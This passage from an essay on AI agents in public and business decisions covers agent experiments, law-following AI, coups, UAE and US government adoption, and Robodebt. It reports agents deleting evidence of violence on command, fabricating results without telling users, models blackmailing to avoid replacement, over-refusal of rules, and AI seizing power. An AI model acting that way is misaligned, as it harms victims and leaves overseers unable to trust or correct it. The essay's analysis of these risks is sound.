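Those four models date from 2023 and 2024. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 with a far more serious order. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and could delete them. Its instructions were to protect profits and obey the chief executive. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote to a colleague for help because he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the agent that the employee had been "taken care of" and asked it to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

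Across ten runs per model, the agents obeyed in 105 of 160 cases. In 85 of those, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the fraud or the violence before the model deleted the messages. Seven models obeyed every time, among them GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large. The four that never obeyed were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Newer models did not always do better, and Gemini 3 Pro obeyed in nine of its ten runs. The test used a single lurid scenario with heavy pressure to obey, and Rivasseau notes that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

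Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested in both sets of experiments, carried out nearly every order to cheat on die rolls but refused every order to cover up violence. A model's refusals may therefore depend on how obviously serious the wrong is. Such an agent could refuse to help an operator commit one dramatic crime, yet it might agree to take a little off each of 50,000 refunds.

Ordinary workplace rules lie between these cases. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that had to observe a regulation while serving users who wanted something else. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points. Some models followed the regulation however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command. Neither benchmark scores nor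 developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. An operator's choice of model therefore partly determines how much an agent will resist a bad instruction.

### Good aims, bad aims and badly stated aims

Agents enlarge good aims too. An officer who wants to remind every café owner a month before their insurance lapses never has the time, but an agent can do it every night. Delegation may even make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that delegating to agents made players more prosocial in a game where they must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which participants dividing money tended to choose the human delegates who gave least away.

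The benefit might not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with others. Agents that behave morally raise co-operation at first. But they also change what selfish and co-operative people each gain, which can make co-operative preferences rarer, so that fewer people want such agents. The model shows only that this could happen.

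Agents make a bad aim easier to carry out because the operator needs fewer accomplices. Somebody who wants 500 fake reviews no longer has to find people willing to write them. Operators can also choose an agent that will comply. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

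An operator may want something acceptable but state the aim so badly that the instruction allows something else. The Max Planck Institute lists pricing systems that were probably not told to cheat, only given a loosely defined profit goal. A ride-sharing app's algorithm urged drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage and triggered higher fares. A rental platform's tool, marketed as maximising profit, allegedly ended up fixing prices unlawfully. These were pricing programs rather than agents built on language models, but the backlog instruction could go wrong in the same way.

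An operator's wording can strongly affect whether an agent complies with the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave agents realistic commercial tasks in which copyrighted material was available. When the instructions did not mention the law, agents often put the task first, and people given the same instructions chose copyrighted works about as often as proprietary models did. When the instructions required compliance, violations fell sharply for every family of models, although people did better than any model tested. When users told the agents to disregard the law, models with openly downloadable weights used far more copyrighted material, while proprietary models were harder to sway.

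Outsiders often can't tell whether an operator's aim is bad or just badly stated. A manager who tells an agent to "maximise profit" may never have thought about price-fixing, or may have hoped for it and preferred not to write it down. The dial in the die-roll experiment gave participants the same deniability. It is harder for operators to claim they didn't foresee the harm if their instructions list what the agent must not do, or if the agent stops to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to measure when agents should ask before acting.

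Agents sometimes act in ways that no one instructed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with broken tools or impossible instructions. Agents commonly guessed a result, switched to another source or fabricated a file without telling the user. Explicit instructions against deception reduced this substantially but did not end it. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing the task. Rivasseau describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned of plans to replace them sometimes resorted to simulated blackmail. Operators therefore have to check what an agent did even when their instructions were good and clear.

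### Power without the co-operation of many

If agents can replace accomplices, they might also replace the many people a ruler depends on. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to coups and to everyday abuses by officials. The argument depends on four premises, each open to dispute.

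O'Keefe and colleagues start from the claim that power today depends on the co-operation of many people. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to go along, and any of them may refuse. Workers can also make a coup less profitable by withholding their labour. One objection is that people often obey. In the die-roll task, 42% of human agents carried out the most dishonest orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite accounts of "astonishing brutality" in prisons despite their human staff.

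But an unreliable check can still be strong when an order needs many people's cooperation. If any of ten officials could block a plan, and each complied independently with a probability of 42%, all ten would comply about once in 5,900 attempts (0.42^10). Real officials influence one another and fear for their jobs, so the true chance would be much higher. Ten copies of one model, however, would tend to answer alike. In Rivasseau's experiment, 11 of the 16 models gave the same verdict in all ten runs. An operator can also test an order on a model in private and switch to another model if it refuses. Trying the same with officials would make each one who refused a witness to the order.

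The next premise is that agents could do these people's work. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind future agents that match human experts at any computer task, and they call the agents of 2025 brittle. Agents have improved greatly since, but in Hong's trial at Epoch AI, even leading models fell short of the standard for an employee. Besides, although an agent can order soldiers to a square or steer a drone, most of those who carry weapons would still be human and could refuse.

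This objection counts more against coups than against smaller abuses. O'Keefe and colleagues list powers that an official's agent could exercise through a computer alone, such as issuing subpoenas, opening tax records and deciding who gets benefits. An official could misuse these powers without an army, and with much less capable agents than a coup would require.

The argument also assumes that the agents would obey. People refuse wrongful orders partly from conscience and partly from fear of punishment, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent has no personal liability to fear. They imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue,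 and the law would no longer deter whoever made the decision.

Developers can, however, train agents to refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much models help users who want to shift power, reports that OpenAI's policies likewise prohibit eroding civic participation. It also examines whether a model's help depends on who is asking and in which language, and cites a study in which eight models became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin.

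Such refusals protect people only if the operator uses a model that makes them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government could commission a specialised model or choose one that obeys. The agents might also be less loyal than a coup needs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make an attempt by less careful ones more dangerous for everyone else.

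Finally, a few people would have to control the agents that matter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several routes: a leader could demand agents loyal only to him, insiders at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. If courts, legislators, journalists and opposition parties have comparable agents, the advantage shrinks by an amount that depends on how unequal the agents are. Keeping power dispersed also has risks. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that the constitution dwells on the dangers of centralisation and largely dismisses those of decentralisation, such as states too weak to act or co-ordinate.

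A coup would require both expert-level agents and exclusive control, and the premises about these are the least certain. The warden's abuse is the nearer risk because it requires only a compliant agent in a post where a person might have hesitated.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building "law-following AIs", agents that are loyal to their operators but refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They want the law to require agents used in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to meet this standard. They would bar agents that do not reliably follow the law from certain posts, much as the law bars some convicted people from police and military jobs.

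An agent that always obeys its operator will break the law if the operator wants it to, so obedience is not enough. Developers could instead give agents moral values that operators can't override, but then a company's staff would be choosing values for everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law more legitimate because people make it through democratic institutions. Courts can also settle what the law means.

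Most agents follow the preferences of one operator, who may be the person a law is meant to restrain. A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* objected that an AI that follows human preferences would already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. The objection works if the AI follows the preferences of people in general rather than those of its operator.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to act as though the law binds them, whatever the chance of detection. They contrast such agents with a figure from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the "bad man" who obeys the law only when he expects punishment to outweigh his gain. An agent built like the bad man would break the law whenever its operator was unlikely to be caught.

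Governments could avoid the problem by not using agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they question it because citizens would lose the benefits of faster services, officials may need trusted agents to supervise untrusted ones, and rival states might adopt agents anyway.

Nobody yet knows how to make an agent follow the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee, and the experiments on purchasing and copyright support this. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a line in the system prompt is not enough by itself. In some models, an operator's contrary instruction can undo much of its effect. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the technical obstacles and the proposal that agents should bear legal duties without becoming legal persons. A Spanish category of entities without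 legal personality is a possible model for this proposal.

The agent must also recognise what is illegal. More than forty scholars discussed this and other difficulties at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have improved quickly at law school exams. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exams have clearer answers than legal practice does. Someone must decide whether an agent should read a statute by its literal words or by its purpose, and that choice applies to every case the agent handles.

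An agent that always follows the law could be harsher than legislators expected. People often resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws, and officials leave many rules largely unenforced. If the licensing agent refused every café that left one centimetre too little clear pavement, it would be applying the rule more strictly than any officer had. The workshop's participants raised a similar concern that automatic monitoring could give force to data-protection rules that authorities have rarely enforced.

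Agents can refuse too much as well as too little. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when those rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In war, a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers who rely on it, while one with loose standards can kill civilians. The workshop report adds that an agent might learn to refuse men more readily than women because men commit more violent crime, which could be illegal discrimination.

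The proposal is weakest where the person abusing power can also change the law. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that an authoritarian state's control of information can reappear in the refusals of language models, so an agent that follows local rules might help enforce censorship. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that lawful conduct is always moral, and they put core parts of constitutional and criminal law first. That would help against a leader who orders something the constitution forbids, but much less if the leader has the constitution amended first. A human official could still refuse the order on grounds of conscience.

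## How governments use agents to decide faster

A café licence is a routine case, with one applicant, one file and an existing rule. Officials also enforce rules against people who haven't applied for anything, write rules, and advise ministers, who choose what the rules should achieve. An agent does different work in each of these tasks, and people discover its mistakes in different ways.

### Four kinds of public decision

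An agent checks routine applications, such as those for licences, permits and benefits, against official records and then drafts or issues a decision. Applicants benefit from getting an answer sooner. They have reason to complain about a wrong refusal, but they usually don't report a wrong approval.

In enforcement, the agent opens the case. For example, it might compare benefit claims with tax records and write to people whose records don't match. Some will have moved and others won't understand the letter, so the office has to decide how to treat people who don't reply. If it treats silence as an admission, the agent can close thousands of cases without anyone checking the facts.

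A new regulation often binds people for decades. Agents can search existing regulations for ones to change, draft the new text and its legal justification, and sort public comments.

Agents can also prepare advice for ministers by summarising reports, comparing options and forecasting effects. Advice has no legal force, so nobody can appeal against it. If a briefing leaves out an option, the minister may never learn that it existed. Military commanders also take such advice, under much greater time pressure.

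### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making", which suggests level four or five on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues. But the sheikh also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which could mean level two, where officials would still make every decision.

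"Half" is equally unclear, because the announcement doesn't specify whether it means half of services or half of the work. If one of a ministry's ten services handles 90% of its cases, an agent that takes over that service has transformed 10% of the ministry's services but 90% of its work.

For the two years of the plan, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on how well they adopt the change, how quickly they implement the new standards, and how well they master AI tools. The framework also provides for a phased roll-out with continuous assessment of its impact. Still, a director who holds an agent back for a month because it misreads foreign birth certificates would score worse on speed, and would get no credit under the announced criteria for officials for the errors she prevented.

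Progress since April has mostly been preparation. In May, the project team was still identifying the requirements for reaching 50%, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. That month, the government launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps to verify data and review taxes, one finds information for staff who answer the public, and one manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. They are mostly described as tools that help officials work faster, and none is described as making a decision alone.

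Next, 50 federal entities each got 90 days to produce an agentic service, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. The 90 days cover choosing a service, designing it and planning its implementation, so an entity could finish on time with a plan and a partly built system. Most of the ten priority areas are internal, such as human resources, procurement, audit and building maintenance. Entities are to favour operations with many transactions, clear written procedures and up-to-date data. This is a sensible place to begin, but it means half of all "operations" could move to agents before any agent decides a citizen's case.

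In August the programme expanded into advice and policy, when more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, foresight and policy-making, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. The National gave the platform's goal in its headline, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). On 27 November the government named 17 partner companies.

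According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees, halving the time that government operations take, and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%. The accuracy target presumably means cutting errors by 90%, since an office that already gets 95% of its cases right can't become 90% more accurate. For that office, errors would fall from 5% of cases to 0.5%.

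Halving the time will be hard if agents speed up only their own steps, as with the 100-day permit. The UAE has begun to work on the other steps. In April the Cabinet also approved a policy under which public bodies collect data once and share it, so applicants might not have to fetch documents that another ministry already holds.

Parts of the UAE's plan are not yet running. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mira, an assistant through which people will be able to request any government service, will begin a phased roll-out in March 2027. It also describes an "Agent Control Tower", which AI systems and human reviewers are to audit continuously. The Ministry of Finance's call centre already uses generative AI. *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (UAE Ministry of Finance, 2026) reports that in the first half of the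 year callers waited eight seconds on average and staff resolved 97% of queries at the first contact. These are the ministry's own figures for handling calls, and a caller with a disputed tax bill may still wait as long as before for a ruling.

Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that the UAE can reach 50% if the target includes services that AI only assists, especially simple ones with many cases. He considers fully autonomous decisions in complex areas much harder because of trust and accountability. In the same article, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC says that the UAE has the computing power it needs, but that redesigning workflows and policies will take years. On the evidence so far, the UAE is on course to meet its target if AI-assisted services count. The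 announcements include no count of decisions that agents have made without an official.

### AI in US rule-making

The United States has no comparable target, but its officials have tried to speed up rulemaking, a much slower kind of decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make, change or repeal a regulation must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final choice. This often takes years. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration that has turned to AI to pursue ambitious regulatory goals while cutting staff.

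In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days.

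Those 30 days would end before the public saw anything, so the plan shortens the stage at which the department's own engineers and lawyers argue about a proposal. Zerzan also wanted quantity. According to meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." He added, "We're flooding the zone." In the terms used earlier, he was willing to accept lower quality in exchange for lower latency and higher throughput.

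An employee told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft only one rule so far, an aviation rule that was still unpublished. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rule-making but seemed to lack the text of the rule. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it marketing.

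The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations and planned to use a second tool, SweetREX, to find candidates. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, says DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and, reportedly, to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But the advocacy group Public Citizen considers it unclear whether DOGE used the tool at all, and the housing department has not commented.

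If Goodwin and Salem are right, how staff had to respond to the tool matters more than how many pages it processed. Staff had to justify any disagreement with its recommendations in writing, but could presumably agree without writing anything. An employee with 200 recommendations and a deadline would then have a reason to accept the doubtful ones. The department could truthfully say that people made every decision, although the procedure pushed them towards accepting the tool's recommendations.

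The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, which summarises a Bloomberg Law report, says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse public comments. Other agencies are using or testing similar tools. Former officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting rules.

### The dispute over disclosure

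People can't challenge a rule over an agency's misuse of AI unless they know the agency used it. In an abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in particular rules and that readers can't reliably detect it (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, but a trucking company can't learn from an inventory whether a model wrote a rule on truck brakes.

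Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that existing law may go further. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal, and an agency that relies on a computer model must explain its assumptions and method. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, therefore filed a comment on one proposed rule, asking which AI product the agency had used, what staff had typed into it, what it had produced and how they had checked the output. Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use of AI, because some uses, such as checking spelling, are hardly critical facts.

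*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, describes two lawsuits from October 2025. One seeks to make the Department of Education disclose how much it uses AI in rule-making. The other seeks records about SweetREX from four agencies and was still unresolved when the memo appeared in May 2026.

An agency could answer that officials have always had help. Junior lawyers, contractors and consultants draft parts of rules, and nobody expects a list of who wrote which part. American courts also tend to presume that officials did their work properly, and they judge a rule by the reasons the agency gives. If the reasons are good, it might not matter who wrote them. Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist.

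Written reasons used to be some evidence of thought, because an official who had to answer 400 comments by hand had to read them. The legal writer Tara Aida, whom Skerry quotes, argues that the law treats the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement, and that the proxy is weaker when reading and drafting take little effort. In a post on Notice & Comment, Governing for Impact imagines the extreme case, in which a model picks the rule to change, decides how, justifies the choice and rebuts the objections, while officials only sign. The file for such a rule might look better than one that people wrote.

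Even an agency that wants to explain its AI tool may be unable to, which Goodwin and Salem attribute to how the government buys AI. It buys most AI through a fast procedure for ordinary commercial goods, under which it generally can't demand more from a supplier than other customers get. This makes it hard to obtain information about training data or audit logs, so an agency that saves time on the purchase may later be unable to defend a decision made with the tool. For AI that supports rule-making, Goodwin and Salem recommend a slower procedure with negotiated terms.

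Skerry also claims that properly checking an AI-written rule and its evidence would probably take longer than having experts write it. Nobody has measured this for regulations. In OpenAI's GDPval test, reviewing the work was much quicker than doing it, but those tasks took hours, and a regulation's supporting record can run to thousands of pages. Skerry's objections to the models themselves, such as their weak grasp of law and difficulty with long documents, will weaken as models improve. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on those flaws, since people affected by a rule would want to know how the agency reached it even if the model made no mistakes.

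Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* uses a court case known as *Learned Societies* to argue that language models are badly suited to push back on misguided or malign instructions, so an agency that treats one as a decision-maker loses an internal check. A career lawyer might tell a general counsel that a "good enough" rule on gas pipelines is not acceptable, whereas Gemini would probably write the rule without objecting. The experiments on delegated cheating are consistent with this argument.

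### Robodebt: a fast decision on a faulty rule

Australia automated a faulty decision years before anyone used language models for such work. From 2015 to 2019, its government used ordinary software with a simple rule to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023.

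Australian welfare law at the time made many benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office, however, held totals that employers reported, usually for a whole year. The scheme turned one into the other by the following steps:

1. The computer compared the earnings a person had declared to the welfare agency with the employer's total at the tax office.
2. Where they differed, the agency sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier.
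3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the computer spread the total evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, often all 26 fortnights of the year.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as though the person had really earned the average.
5. It treated the difference between the benefit paid and the recalculated benefit as a debt, and in many cases the agency added a 10% recovery fee.

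Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
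| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the computer calculates a debt of A$5,525, which a 10% fee raises to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer if somebody earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady wages seldom need unemployment benefit. The method was least accurate for casual workers, students and people between jobs, who were also the most likely to be in the agency's records.

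Before the automated scheme, officers investigated mismatches by hand and could ask employers for the missing payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its height in late 2016, the scheme started about 20,000 a week. It could start more cases largely because officers no longer did the slow step of finding out when the person had earned the money. Recipients had to do that work instead.

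When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's figures show that the scheme also lost money. Officials had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts.

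In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, so the long exposure was not due to slow detection of the error. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later stated that no change in the law was necessary, and it did not explain the averaging.

The scheme kept running despite further warnings. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, each ruling helped one person but did not change the computer's rule. The Royal Commission found that the departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department left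 it as a draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised against it and while a test case was pending in the Federal Court.

Several incentives kept the rule in place. The budget already included the expected savings, so ending the rule would have left a shortfall. Officials who raised the legal problem risked their careers. Recipients who gave up and paid made the scheme look successful. And because people had to disprove their own debts, the agency could treat a missing payslip as proof that they owed the money.

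A modern agent might have done the same task much better by writing to employers, reading scanned payslips and working out actual fortnightly earnings. But the department had lawful and accurate methods in 2015 and chose a cheaper one instead. Under the same instructions, a more capable agent could have used that cheaper method too and sent more persuasive letters.

### Whether government lacks speed

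Robodebt is relevant to a disagreement about what agents will do for public administration. *The Agentic State* (2025), by Luukas Ilves and colleagues, takes the optimistic view. It argues that agents could work towards outcomes that officials set, whereas today's systems follow a fixed sequence of forms and approvals. A public body could then offer a service before anyone applies, monitor companies continuously between inspections, and revise a rule when data shows that it isn't working. Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, presented this vision at the UAE's retreat in May, according to Dubai Media Office.

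The legal scholar Nick Caputo reaches a similar conclusion from his definition of bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". On that definition, a technology that can perceive, reason and remember cheaply should improve bureaucracy. Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps to grow with it. He also thinks AI could make bureaucracy easier for outsiders to examine, since an agency could explain its reasoning in a form that people, or their own AI systems, can follow.

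In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that Caputo describes what agencies can produce but leaves out what their officials are trying to achieve. More capacity doesn't change whom an agency wants to please or what its staff get promoted for. If an agency settles a policy first and justifies it afterwards, AI will help it write longer and more polished justifications. Broughel predicts "scrutability theater", doubting that the reasoning an agency displays is always the reasoning it used.

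Broughel adds that agencies could become worse informed as comments become cheap to produce. A detailed comment on a proposed rule used to be expensive, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once anybody can produce an expert-sounding comment for nothing, an agency may discount them all, and people who know the subject may stop commenting. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer a low price for every car, so owners of good cars don't sell. Public bodies may also face a surge in requests and objections of every kind.

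In his response to Broughel, Caputo concedes that more capability might not bring more accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could change agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee them directly. Officials might write a more honest 2,000-page justification if they know that thousands of readers can check it overnight.

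Robodebt mostly supports Broughel's argument. The government had the relevant knowledge in 2014 but didn't act on it until 2019, and faster analysis would not have shortened the delay. The Transportation Department's wish for "good enough" rules and the UAE's decision to grade ministers on speed of adoption also fit his argument. But the Australian case gives Caputo's response some support too. If outsiders had been able to read and compare the tribunal's rulings from 2017, they would have seen the same legal error repeating, and the scheme might have ended sooner. Public AI tools can only examine what a government publishes, so whether Caputo is right depends heavily on the outcome of the fight over disclosure.

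Broughel's argument also applies better to licensing than to rule-making. The licensing office and the café owner both want a correct answer soon, and nobody gains much from an elaborate justification, so extra capacity clears the queue. In rule-making, the parties want different things. Skerry, who opposes any use of AI in rule-making, says the largest obstacle to new rules is corporate and political opposition to finalising them. If so, producing a draft in 20 minutes leaves the main cause of delay in place.

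### The value of deliberation and the cost of delay

Delay can be useful because it gives people time to tell an office what it doesn't know. Robodebt's recipients, for example, knew which months they had worked. Broughel notes that when the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal programme offices, almost all reported that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. The offices had a reason to sound open-minded when describing their own conduct, but they probably didn't invent every change. Even when consultation doesn't change a rule, people who lose the argument may accept the result more readily if somebody heard them out.

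However, a long process does not guarantee deliberation. If a model summarises the comments and drafts the replies, and an official signs them on day 60, the public has waited two months for little consideration. But an agent that sorts 10,000 comments by topic in an hour could leave staff with eight weeks to think about the 50 that raise something new. Goodwin and Salem favour a slower process for consequential decisions but accept that spending months ordering routine goods makes no sense.

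Waiting also does serious harm. In 2020 the GAO found that, of roughly nine million Americans who appealed a denial of disability benefits between 2008 and 2019, about 110,000 died before a final decision. About 48,000 went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019. Many of those who died were gravely ill and would have died anyway, and the figures don't show how many bankruptcies earlier payment would have prevented.

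A rough calculation makes the trade-off explicit. A delay is worth having if:

chance that it reveals a mistake × cost of the mistake > people waiting × daily cost to each × days of delay

Suppose a 60-day consultation has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $50 million. The expected saving is $5 million. If 20,000 people each lose $2 a day while they wait, the delay costs $2.4 million and is worth it, but at $10 a day it costs $12 million and is not. This calculation leaves out the value of being heard. It also adds together losses that fall on different people, and those who wait for a benefit are usually poorer than the taxpayers who would bear the cost of a mistake.

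The same office can reasonably be quick to pay benefits and slow to claim debts. If it pays a benefit a week early to someone who turns out not to qualify, the state loses a small sum that it may recover, but a false debt can leave a family without rent money. Robodebt's designers automated the process of claiming money from people who had little, and left those people to do the slow work of proving they didn't owe it.

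## How businesses use agents to decide faster

People who received Robodebt notices could not switch to another welfare agency. A company usually loses customers if it bills them for money they don't owe, so it has a stronger reason than a government department to find its errors. But competition also gives it a reason to decide quickly and check less.

### The decisions firms hand over first

Companies now widely use agents to write software and conduct business, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Saxena reports in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* that banks, payment networks and lenders already use agents to carry out transactions, route credit decisions and manage purchasing. Agents also set prices and, as on Taobao, handle customers' questions.

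In all these areas, a firm can usually check the result cheaply and reverse many of the errors it finds.

| Decision | How the firm can check it | How it can reverse it | What it may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | Run automated tests | Restore the earlier version | Data that the faulty version deleted |
| Purchase | Compare the order with stock and budget | Cancel or return it | Money spent on fresh or custom-made goods |
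| Price | Compare it with the cost | Change it back | Losses on sales already made |
| Customer case | See whether the customer complains again | Refund or replace | Customers who left without complaining |
| Payment or trade | Match it against the accounts | Ask for the money back, or trade the other way | Money the recipient keeps, or a loss on the second trade |

Decisions such as closing a factory or buying a competitor meet neither condition. The firm may not know for years whether it chose well, and by then it can't undo the decision.

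It is hard to say how many firms have handed decisions to agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which a large majority of executives plan to deploy agents within three years. Plans often slip, and a company could count as having deployed agents if it uses one in a single office. The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. In August 2025, just under 10% said they had. That figure is more than a year old and covers AI of every kind, so it gives only a rough upper limit on how many businesses were using agents this way at the time.

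A firm that has adopted agents may still give them little of its work, as Alibaba did in the Taobao experiment. Gong expects agents in finance to work mostly under supervision in the near term, as assistants, monitors and tools that execute trades within set limits.

### Project Vend: a whole business run by an agent

In 2025, in the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an agent run a small vending shop, which lost money. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius and running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, reordered goods and answered customers on the chat service Slack. People restocked the shelves, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

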